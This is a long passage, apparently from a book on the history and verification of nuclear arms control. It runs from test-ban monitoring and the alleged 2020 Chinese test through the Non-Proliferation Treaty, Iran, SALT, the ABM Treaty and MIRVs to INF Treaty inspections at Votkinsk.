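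The United States alleges explosions too small for the network to identify. In February 2026 the State Department accused China of having secretly tested a nuclear device on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its old test site in the western desert. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had broken its obligations as a signatory. China called the charge groundless and said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests.

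The test-ban network recorded two tiny tremors that day, twelve seconds apart, but they were too weak for Floyd's staff to say what caused them. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found strong compressional waves in a signal from the area, which fits an explosion. But it had only one good station, and a natural earthquake can look the same, so it would neither confirm nor refute the accusation. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, was just as inconclusive.

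American officials say that China muffled the blast by setting it off in a large underground cavity. A US National Academies report estimated that doing this in hard rock could make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 300-ton test would look like one of about 8 to 15 tons. Kitov (2026) says in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that routine monitoring cannot catch a weapon-sized explosion hidden in this way, but that comparing signals with recordings of earlier events can lower the detection threshold. Two American weapons-laboratory experts think such comparisons might reveal explosions of a few tons at a known test site, though proving what caused such a small tremor is harder than detecting it.

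Whether the gap matters depends on what a country could learn by cheating. According to the same National Academies report, tests below 100 tons could help with safety and with simple low-yield bombs, while tests of 100 to 1,000 tons could improve more advanced designs. That would have some value for China, which has conducted 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. But no country could test a new hydrogen bomb at full power without being detected.

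The treaty allows inspectors to visit a site when it is unclear whether a test took place there. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were rehearsing such an inspection in Namibia. Real inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force, and the United States and China are among the countries delaying it. In *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026), Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, calls the treaty "a fig leaf" because its monitors miss small tests. He has a point about the monitors, but ratification would give the United States the right to request an inspection.

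Yeaw said that the United States would test to match China and Russia but would not return to huge explosions in the open air. He gave no date. Russia says it will not test as long as the United States does not, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*. If both governments mean what they say, they are in a stag hunt, and the danger comes from suspicion about tests that nobody can confirm. No country had openly resumed testing by November 2026. An underground blast in Nevada that September used chemical explosives and was meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests, according to NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains American warheads.

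### The bargain of 1968

Kennedy hoped that a test ban would keep new countries from getting the bomb. A ban could have helped, but it could not have been enough, because a simple uranium bomb doesn't need a test. The United States dropped one on Hiroshima without testing the design first. Stopping the spread required limits on the weapons or the material used to make them.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises only five nuclear powers, the countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to help any other country get nuclear weapons, and all other members promise not to build or acquire them. In return, those other members keep the right to civilian nuclear energy, and all members agree to negotiate in good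 faith towards nuclear disarmament. A member can leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Almost every country has joined, but Israel, India and Pakistan never have.

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of this treaty together in the middle of the Cold War, which is good evidence that rivals can agree. They gave up little, since it mainly restricted other countries. But before the treaty was finished, the United States did give up a plan for a shared NATO nuclear force, which the Soviets feared would give West Germany a say over nuclear weapons. Kennedy had discussed the plan at the press conference where he made his forecast.

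Inspectors from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, check compliance through what the treaty calls safeguards. Each country without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material. Inspectors visit to measure it and leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved it. They aim to detect a loss before the country could turn the missing material into a bomb. The agency's benchmark for one bomb is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the explosive kind of uranium.

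Inspectors who audit only declared material can easily miss a secret plant, which is how Iraq's programme escaped notice in the 1980s. In response, the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted an additional protocol in 1997 that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Countries can choose whether to accept it.

### Sweden, South Africa and North Korea

Sweden shows that a capable country can want the bomb and then decide against it. It was neutral, rich and near the Soviet Union. In the 1950s its supreme commander argued publicly for nuclear weapons, and military scientists worked out how to make them with plutonium from Swedish reactors. In 1958 the government restricted the scientists to research on protection against nuclear attack, but they interpreted this limit broadly enough to keep open the option of building a bomb.

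Support for a Swedish bomb fell over the next few years. The governing Social Democrats were split, and the party's women's organisation campaigned hard against the bomb. Officers began to see that it would take money from aircraft and other forces. Many also came to expect that American nuclear weapons would deter an attack on Sweden, although Sweden had no treaty guaranteeing this. By the time Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, it had more or less decided against the bomb, so the treaty probably did more to make that decision binding than to cause it.

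South Africa built six uranium bombs during the 1980s and started a seventh, but never tested any of them. President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled after taking office in 1989, as Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and white rule was coming to an end. Critics suspect that his government did not want to leave the bombs to Nelson Mandela's party. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk disclosed the bombs publicly in 1993.

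IAEA inspectors then had to establish that South Africa had hidden nothing. They went through the production records, visited the places they asked to see and found no sign that anything was missing. The task was much like the one in Iraq, but de Klerk wanted the world to believe him and had no reason to fear that the inspectors would help anyone kill him.

North Korea is the strongest example for the pessimists. It joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors check its declaration until 1992. Their samples soon showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. It threatened to leave the treaty in 1993, then accepted a deal with the United States in 1994 that froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze held under inspection until late 2002, when it collapsed after Washington accused North Korea of secretly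 working on uranium as well. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

Detecting violations sustains an arms control agreement only if someone is willing to punish them. Inspectors caught North Korea cheating about fourteen years before its first nuclear test. Other governments had time to respond, but an attack on the reactor might have started a war in which North Korean artillery shelled Seoul, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse.

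### Why so few countries have the bomb

Most of the countries without nuclear weapons probably never wanted them, since a bomb is expensive and Portugal or Uruguay would have little use for one. But lack of interest does not account for the ones Kennedy was worried about. Scholars have counted around thirty countries that at least looked into building a bomb, and only ten, including South Africa, have built one.

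West Germany, Japan and South Korea relied on American nuclear weapons as a substitute for their own. But Britain and France were also American allies, and both built their own. South Korea started a secret programme in the 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops from the country, and dropped it when the Americans threatened to end their support. Taiwan gave in to similar pressure twice. In both countries, the threat was largely to withdraw the protection that the United States provided.

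The historian Francis Gavin thinks people underrate how hard Washington worked, sometimes with Soviet help, to stop both friends and enemies from getting the bomb. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert, and pressure from both superpowers made South Africa abandon the test, though not the programme. The political scientist Nicholas Miller adds that sanctions work mostly by deterring countries from starting a weapons programme. The best-known failures, such as North Korea, involve countries that had little American trade or aid to lose. Pakistan is harder for this view to explain. It depended on American aid, but Washington tolerated its weapons programme in the 1980s because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviets in Afghanistan.

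The treaty's effect is hard to isolate because countries that don't want the bomb are the most likely to join. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this statistically and still found that members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Such corrections can miss things, but inspections offer a plausible reason for the result, since they let neighbours stop worrying about each other. Argentina and Brazil both had secret enrichment programmes under military rule. In 1991, under civilian governments, they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear plants, and neither built a bomb.

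None of these causes explains every case, and they seem to have reinforced each other. Which cause was most important hardly matters for the claim that nuclear weapons were bound to spread. It matters more for the future, because a country that gave up the bomb in return for American protection may reconsider if it comes to doubt that protection.

### The Review Conference and Iran

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet about every five years to review it. In May 2026, after four weeks in New York, they failed to agree on a final document for the third conference in a row. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) notes that they last adopted one in 2010. The 2026 conference failed even though negotiators had weakened the draft by removing a reference to Iran's non-compliance, expressions of concern about North Korea, and a call for new American–Russian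 arms talks.

The 11th NPT Review Conference ended without a final document, though the treaty stays in force. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the failure to a deadlock over Iran, whereas Jiji Press attributes it to differences over disarmament. In November, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still described divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy, the three main parts of the treaty's 1968 bargain.

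Iran is a member of the treaty and has always denied wanting a bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal limited its uranium enrichment to 3.67 per cent, but the United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent usual in weapons. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and again in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

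Before the first strikes, IAEA inspectors put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, a little over ten times the agency's yardstick for one bomb. This is consistent with the agency's estimate that the stock could make up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The agency no longer knows where the uranium is. Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites in late 2025, according to Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*, but they have not returned to the bombed ones. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in September 2026 inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station, and the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance.

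On 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, refused access to the damaged sites until the war ends for good and Iran's conditions are met. He suggests in La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) that the request for inspections was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. That may be an excuse, but a damage report would be useful to anyone planning another strike.

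The bombing probably set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that his agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the damaged plants. But Iran could move 440 kilograms of uranium by road, and without inspectors nobody outside the country can be sure it hasn't.

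## Missiles and missile defences, 1957–1979

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet government announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent in about half an hour. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States had no defence against ICBMs, and its officials had very little idea how many the Soviets would build.

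### The missile gap

In late 1957 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 100 ICBMs by 1960, and Air Force intelligence expected 500, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. At the end of 1960 the Soviets had two. The forecasts for mid-1961 came down over time but were still far too high. Day's *Of myths and missiles* puts the real number for mid-1961 at four.

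| Who estimated, and when | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | about 200 |
| CIA, early 1960 | 100 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | about 50 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| Later count | 4 |

Bird and Bird point out in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that all the 1960 estimates rested on little more than a few flight tests and guesses about factories. The highest came from the Air Force, which had the most to gain from a large Soviet threat. Analysts mostly forecast what the Soviets could build, and the public compared this with what the United States planned to build. Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the number of missiles didn't matter much as long as the Americans believed in Soviet power.

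American analysts had to look everywhere the missiles might be to show that they did not exist. Spy planes could not cover enough ground, but in August 1960 the first successful CORONA satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In September 1961, after ruling out many suspected sites, the agencies issued the low estimate printed in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). It concluded that the Soviets had probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were too cumbersome, and to wait for a better model. Air Force intelligence still thought there were about 50.

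By then the United States had already responded. After Sputnik it had started or sped up about a dozen programmes for attacking the Soviet Union. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and on 30 January 1961, ten days after taking office, he ordered faster production of Polaris, a missile that submarines could fire from underwater. On 28 March he announced a second acceleration, to 29 submarines and 464 missiles, as Shapley recounts in *Promise and Power*.

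Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, says in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that within three or four weeks of taking office he found that the gap was "exactly the reverse" of what people had thought. If he remembered correctly, the second acceleration came after he knew this, so the false alarm can't fully explain the American build-up. Submarines were hard to destroy in a surprise attack, which was a good reason to want them however many missiles the Soviets had.

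By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos and 656 Polaris launchers at sea. McNamara (1967), in *Mutual Deterrence*, defended planning for the "worst plausible case". But he admitted in the same speech that, with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal.

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) objected to drawing a general lesson from the missile gap, arguing that American analysts had underestimated Soviet deployments for much longer than the roughly three years in which they overestimated them. He added that American spending on strategic forces had fallen steeply since 1956–61. His evidence is a serious problem for the view that each side automatically matched the other, since the Americans stopped adding launchers in 1967 while the Soviets kept building. But the overestimates behind the missile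 gap still helped to produce the American lead that the Soviets were trying to erase.

### A freeze in 1964 and a limit in 1972

In January 1964 President Johnson tried to stop the build-up by proposing that both sides explore a freeze on the numbers and kinds of their strategic bombers and missiles, including defensive missiles. His officials then argued over how to verify it. According to its own history of the Johnson years, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was readier than the CIA or the Pentagon to rely on unilateral monitoring. The State Department's *Summary of Actions* shows that in June officials had still not settled what controls to put on launchers, how far to limit research and testing, or whether spot inspections needed aircraft overhead.

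The American plan presented in August required inspections, though it did not say how many. The Soviets called them excessive. Their negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, hinted privately that some agreement might be possible if Washington dropped the inspections, but he made no counter-offer. The freeze was also unattractive to Moscow because it would have preserved the American lead in ICBMs, which was about four to one in 1964. As with Churchill's proposed naval holiday, the government in second place was unwilling to stay there.

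By 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. The two governments had opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969, and in Moscow in May 1972 they signed the two agreements known as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty covered defences, and the Interim Agreement froze offensive launchers for five years.

| Interim Agreement | United States | Soviet Union |
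|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers, at most | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, at most | 44 | 62 |

Each country had to retire older launchers to reach its full number of submarine launchers, so neither could keep all its ICBMs as well. The combined limits were 1,710 launchers for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union. The United States could accept the smaller number partly because the agreement did not limit bombers, where it had a large lead, and partly because it was ahead in putting several warheads on one missile.

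SALT I had no inspectors. Each side used satellites to count the other's silos, which took many months to dig, and submarines, which came out of a few known shipyards. Satellites could not detect spare missiles in a shed, so the agreement limited launchers but not stored missiles. Each side also formally agreed not to interfere with the other's spy satellites or deliberately hide things from them, even though Moscow had spent years calling inspections a cover for spying.

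Better satellites explain only part of the change. The United States had been counting Soviet missile sites from space since 1961, and Khrushchev had remarked in 1963 that both sides could photograph each other that way. By 1972 the two sides were roughly equal, so neither had to freeze itself into a clearly inferior position. American officials had also stopped trying to control everything in Johnson's proposed freeze and settled for limiting what a satellite could see. This made agreement much easier but left a large gap in the limits.

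### Why limit defences?

An anti-ballistic missile system uses radars to find incoming warheads and interceptors to destroy them. Limiting such systems seems odd, since they are meant to save lives, and Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, thought so too. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Johnson and McNamara pressed him to limit defences, and he answered that offensive weapons were the real cause of tension. Read's *Discussion of ABMs and Strategic Arms Limitations at Glassboro* records that he was also shocked by McNamara's point that offensive weapons cost less than defences.

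McNamara's argument depended on retaliation. Each government wanted to be sure that, even after a surprise attack, it could fire back enough warheads to destroy the attacker. He thought 400 warheads of about a megaton each would kill more than a third of the Soviet population and destroy half its industry. Suppose that half of a country's warheads survive the first attack and that each enemy interceptor stops one of the rest. With D interceptors in the way, the country needs

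2 × (400 + D)

warheads to begin with. That makes 800 if the enemy has no defence, 1,000 if it has 100 interceptors and 2,800 if it has 1,000. Real interceptors would probably have stopped far fewer, but a cautious planner could not count on that. The other side would then see 2,000 extra warheads, and it couldn't be sure that they were only for retaliation.

In September 1967 McNamara warned that a heavy American missile defence would push the Soviets to build enough missiles to offset it, which he called an "action-reaction phenomenon" (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). In the same speech, he announced that the United States would build a light defence against China.

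The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, and a protocol of 1974 cut this to one site. The Soviets kept theirs around Moscow. The Americans built theirs to protect missile silos in North Dakota and shut it down within months of finishing it. The treaty also banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles, and restricted large radars. The radar limits mattered because a country that wanted to break out of the treaty would have to start by building these radars, which were easy to see and took years to finish.

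The Soviets broke this rule. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia, where the treaty did not allow that kind of radar. Moscow insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space, but admitted the violation in 1989 and took the radar down. This is a good example of detection in time, since a single unfinished radar could not defend the country.

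Even a small missile defence led the other side to aim more weapons at it. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) reports that American war plans opened with massive nuclear attacks on Soviet anti-missile sites, and still did after the treaty because Moscow kept its 100 interceptors. A national system would probably have drawn many more warheads.

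### Several warheads on one missile

Engineers could also beat a defence by fitting one missile with several warheads, known as multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). The missile carries them on a small manoeuvring stage called a bus. After the main rocket burns out, the bus releases the warheads one at a time, changing course between releases so that each falls towards a different target. The defender then needs several interceptors for each missile.

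American planners first wanted MIRVs largely because they expected the Soviet Union to build a large missile defence. *Recommended FY67-71 SRF*, a budget memorandum from November 1965, included money for a Minuteman III with MIRVs and for Poseidon, a new submarine missile that would later carry them. MIRVs also let the military cover more targets without paying for more silos and submarines, which helped McNamara resist Air Force requests for more missiles. If accurate enough, they could destroy enemy missiles in their silos.

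This last use made them dangerous to both sides. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles, all in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, a country that fired all its missiles would destroy at most 500 of the enemy's and have none left. With three warheads per missile, it could target all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. In a crisis, both governments would then have a reason to fire before their own missiles were hit.

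The United States first flight-tested MIRVs in August 1968. For a short time, a ban on further tests might have stopped the weapon, because no general would rely on a weapon that had never worked in a test. Tests were also easy to detect, since radars and listening posts could follow the separate warheads as they fell. Vannevar Bush had made much the same case for a ban on hydrogen bomb tests in 1952. Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to suspend MIRV tests in 1969. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 to urge the president to propose that the United States and the Soviet Union both suspend deployment.

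President Nixon continued the tests. In SALT that same month, his negotiators offered a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, but only with on-site inspections. The Soviets offered to ban production and deployment but not testing. Each proposal suited the country that made it, because the Americans had already done most of their testing and the Soviets had not tested a MIRV at all. The Soviet version would have left them free to catch up, and nobody could have checked compliance without entering factories. The first Minuteman IIIs went into their silos in June 1970.

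After that, a ban on MIRVs was much harder to verify. A country that had already tested its MIRVs no longer needed visible tests to know that they would work. Satellite photographs could show a silo but not how many warheads were under the missile's nose cone. Inspectors would have had to look inside, and the superpowers did not agree to such inspections until much later.

The Interim Agreement limited launchers but not warheads. By the late 1970s the United States had put three warheads on 550 of its 1,054 ICBMs, which gave it 2,154 ICBM warheads. It had also put Poseidon, with about ten warheads per missile, on 31 of its 41 submarines. Counting the remaining Polaris missiles at one target each, the same 1,710 launchers could hit about 7,300 targets, more than four times as many as before.

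The Soviets first tested MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them soon after. Their missiles were bigger and could carry more, so on land they gained even more from the loophole. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) explains that multiple warheads allowed the Soviet Union to overtake the United States in land-based forces. The Americans had wanted MIRVs partly to counter a Soviet missile defence, but SALT had by then kept that defence very small, and Soviet MIRVs now threatened American silos.

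SALT II, which the two governments signed in June 1979, partly got around the problem by counting every missile of a type that had ever flown with MIRVs as if it carried them. Satellites could usually identify a missile's type, even though they could not show whether it carried MIRVs. The treaty allowed each side 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250, of which no more than 820 could be ICBM launchers with MIRVs. These limits were generous. The 818 such missiles that the Soviet Union had by the mid-1980s were within the limit of 820, yet they carried roughly 5,800 warheads. The Senate never voted on SALT II, because President Carter asked it to stop considering the treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both countries still more or less kept to its main limits until 1986.

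Henry Kissinger, Nixon's former national security adviser, said in December 1974 that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about what a world with MIRVs would be like. William Hyland, who had worked for him, later called the failure to ban MIRVs the key decision in the history of SALT.

Defenders of the decision say that the Soviet Union would have refused a ban anyway. Their case is strong, because a test ban in 1970 would have left the Americans with a nearly finished weapon and the Soviets with nothing, and governments that are behind have generally rejected such offers. But Washington never offered Moscow the simplest ban, a test ban without inspectors, before the American tests had got far. The best time to offer it was probably before August 1968, when neither side had flown a MIRV. By 1970 the United States was asking the Soviets to accept inspectors as well as second place,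 so their refusal is weak evidence of what they would have done earlier.

### Three reasons to sign

The ABM Treaty lasted much longer than the Interim Agreement, and people with different aims supported it. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, by John D. Maurer (not the Maurer who wrote about the Anglo-German naval race), distinguishes three aims of arms control. Some people want disarmament, hoping to weaken the groups that promote weapons and war. Others want stability, which means limiting weapons that make it tempting to strike first. Others want advantage, which means limits that favour their own country over its rival. Maurer argues that agreements succeed when they serve several of these aims, and that the ABM Treaty came to serve all three.

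Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, wanted an advantage over the Soviets. They thought American electronics would eventually produce a far better missile defence than anything the Soviets could build, and in 1969 they proposed a twelve-site system. The Senate approved the first part only when the vice president broke a 50–50 tie. Laird and Packard then decided that if Congress would not pay for a big American system, they should limit the Soviet one as well. This put them on the same side as Smith, who wanted limits because he thought missile defences were dangerous whichever country had them.

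The Pentagon soon had second thoughts. When Congress seemed willing to pay for more sites to protect missile silos, defense officials asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. Later they wanted thousands of small interceptors beside the silos while the Soviets stayed at one site. Nixon and Kissinger concluded that Moscow would accept only equal terms. Laird and Packard still got permission to keep researching and testing, and a clause letting either country withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. They saw the treaty as a way to hold the Soviets back until American technology and Congress were ready.

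Advocates of disarmament came to support the ABM Treaty mainly in the 1980s, when they began to see limits on defences as a condition for deep cuts in offensive weapons. The treaty therefore did not need all three groups to pass in 1972. Maurer's account also rests mostly on one treaty, and almost any agreement that wins a large majority will have supporters with different motives. Only a comparison with failed agreements could show that the mixture of motives made the difference. Still, his evidence counts against the view that arms control requires governments to give up competing, since the treaty held for thirty years even though some of the officials behind it intended to go on competing.

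It is less clear how much the United States gave up. The Senate was unlikely to pay for a national defence in 1972, and Kissinger's office, in its *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), expected critics to say that the treaty left America with a worthless defence of its missiles and a useless one for Washington. But Laird and Packard had badly wanted more, and later presidents had to work within limits they might otherwise have exceeded. After Ronald Reagan started research on a much more ambitious defence in 1983, his officials tried to reinterpret the treaty to allow more testing.

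### After the treaty

By the late 1990s many who had supported the treaty because they saw an advantage in it thought that missile defence technology was ready. They also worried about North Korea and Iran, which had never been parties to the treaty. President Clinton asked Russia to agree to changes, and Russia refused. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) reported in November 2001 that the Bush administration had put off some tests because it wanted Russian help after the September 11 attacks. The administration gave notice of withdrawal in December, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002.

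The next day Russia renounced START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with MIRVs. The end of the limit on defences therefore also ended the best chance in thirty years to get rid of those missiles. But the two countries continued to reduce their deployed warheads for years, and the new offensive race that supporters of the ABM Treaty had feared did not follow at once. One reason may be that the United States built a small system, intended mainly to stop North Korean missiles. Its 44 interceptors in Alaska and California are fewer than the treaty had allowed at a single site. In 2018 Vladimir Putin nevertheless presented several new Russian weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as an answer to the American withdrawal.

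The United States now plans something much larger. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield against missiles from any opponent, which he later named Golden Dome. That May he put its cost at about $175 billion and promised it would be working before he left office in January 2029. The plan includes interceptors in space, which the ABM Treaty had banned. These were still in development in 2026. Russia and China called the project deeply destabilising in a joint statement in May 2025. Their planners don't know how many interceptors the United States will build or how well they will work, so they face the same calculation that worried McNamara, but without a treaty to limit D.

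## Missiles destroyed under inspection, 1987–2026

The SALT agreements worked without inspectors because missile silos do not move. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile carried on a large truck. It could deliver three warheads about 5,000 kilometres, far enough to reach most West European capitals from deep inside the Soviet Union. SALT did not limit it because its range fell just short of the 5,500 kilometres at which SALT II counted a missile as intercontinental.

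The SS-20 burned solid fuel, so it was quick to fire, and its crew could keep it hidden until they raised it for launch. A launcher that a satellite photographed in the afternoon could be gone that night. Nobody could count such missiles from space with much confidence, so a ban would need inspectors, whom Moscow had refused to admit for forty years.

### A proposal that nobody expected Moscow to accept

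In December 1979 NATO decided to offer talks on these missiles while preparing to deploy 572 American ones in Western Europe. Of these, 108 were Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 were cruise missiles, which fly low and are hard to spot. In November 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped the SS-20 and its older missiles of similar range.

According to a history by former negotiators (Brookings, 2016), most analysts thought the "zero-zero" proposal had no chance. Some of its supporters seem to have liked it for that reason. In *No Losers*, Perkovich writes that Richard Perle, a Pentagon official, persuaded Reagan to propose it when hawks needed to look interested in arms control to get money for new weapons.

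For two years the talks produced no agreement, much as the pessimists expected. In 1982 the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, took a walk in the woods and privately discussed a compromise of 75 launchers for each side in Europe, but neither government would support it. The Soviets walked out in November 1983 as the first Pershing IIs reached West Germany.

Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and dropped the Soviet conditions one at a time. That October he stopped asking for compensation for British and French nuclear weapons. A year later he offered to remove all the missiles from Europe, and in July 1987 he agreed to give up those in Asia too. On 8 December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

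Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West so that he could reform his own country. But the negotiators' history also gives a good deal of credit to the American missiles. The Soviets believed that the Pershing II could reach Moscow with very little warning, and they preferred giving up all their own missiles to facing that threat. If that is right, building the American missiles helped to bring about their elimination. Building weapons in order to bargain them away is risky, because if the talks fail, both sides are left with more weapons than before. The approach had already failed with MIRVs, which the United States built and then kept.

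### Inspections "anytime, anywhere"

In the first round of talks the United States had proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", with almost unlimited access to anything connected with missiles. The Soviets refused because they expected the inspectors to spy. Coe and Vaynman report that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, because it was confident that Moscow would refuse and look bad. Soviet refusals of such offers are therefore poor evidence of how the Soviets would have answered a serious one.

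By 1987 it was no longer safe to assume that Moscow would refuse inspections. The Soviet negotiator Yuli Vorontsov pointed out that the American plan now stationed inspectors only at the factory gate, while his government would let them inside. Some of this was probably bluff, but the papers of one of Gorbachev's advisers show that Moscow was seriously considering factory inspections.

American officials now worried about the trade-off between transparency and security that Moscow had complained about for decades. Soviet inspectors in American plants might learn about stealth aircraft, radar and manufacturing methods. People in Washington began to call the original idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let the Soviets inspect a Kellogg's cereal factory. The CIA recommended no on-site inspections at all. In 1988 General William Burns, who then ran the Arms Control and Disarmament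 Agency, told Congress that inspections anywhere at any time would have put American security at unnecessary risk.

Soviet political leaders were coming to doubt that inspections were so dangerous. At a Politburo meeting on conventional forces in August 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, objected that inspectors would find Soviet divisions in Europe weak and disorganised and "see all that shame". The civilians outvoted him. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that opposition to inspections had basically been an effort to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies".

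The British Admiralty had said something similar in 1932, when it feared that inspectors would discover its empty stores. But Coe and Vaynman think the weaknesses Shevardnadze had in mind threatened Soviet careers more than Soviet defences. Inspections might even have helped Gorbachev supervise his arms industry. Some earlier Soviet refusals may also have protected officials more than the country, though it is hard to say how many.

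### A watch at the factory gate

The final INF treaty limited inspectors mostly to places that each side had declared. The two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bases. Inspectors then visited to check the starting numbers, watched crews destroy the missiles, and returned to confirm that bases had closed. They could also visit listed sites at short notice. Reagan explained to the Senate, in a message reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*, that this design also protected sensitive American and allied sites that the treaty did not cover.

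The difficulty of inspecting a factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, nearly wrecked the deal. The factory had assembled SS-20s and would go on assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles were almost identical, and their canisters and railway cars looked much alike. If inspectors opened no canisters, the Soviets could ship SS-20s as SS-25s, but opening every canister would reveal far too much about the SS-25. The Soviets disclosed the problem only in the last weeks of the talks.

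The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from the official history, describes the negotiators' answer. From July 1988, up to 30 Americans could live outside the Votkinsk plant, patrol its perimeter and watch its gates at all hours, but they could not go in. Up to 30 Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. Both sides could continue monitoring for up to 13 years.

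When a railway car big and heavy enough to hold an SS-20 left Votkinsk, the Americans could weigh it, measure it and scan the missile inside with an X-ray machine called CargoScan. They mainly checked the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. A narrow image was enough to show this difference without revealing how the SS-25 worked.

Coe and Vaynman credit the Americans with this solution. In late 1983, the Pentagon had asked Sandia National Laboratories to study ways of monitoring factory gates, and Sandia built a full-scale site to test them. According to the official history, Soviet negotiators proposed the imaging devices. Both accounts could be true if the Soviets offered the right to use a scanner and the Americans supplied one that worked.

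The Americans could also open eight canisters a year, in case the Soviets found a way to fool the scanner. Suppose that the factory shipped 80 missiles a year and that ten of them were disguised SS-20s. If inspectors chose eight canisters at random, their chance of finding at least one SS-20 would be

1 − C(70, 8) / C(80, 8),

or about 67 per cent in the first year and 97 per cent over three years. A single disguised missile would have a 90 per cent chance of getting through in a year. The shipment figures are invented, but they show what the openings were good for. One extra SS-20 would hardly have mattered to a country with thousands of other warheads, and anyone trying to build a secret force of them would probably have been caught.

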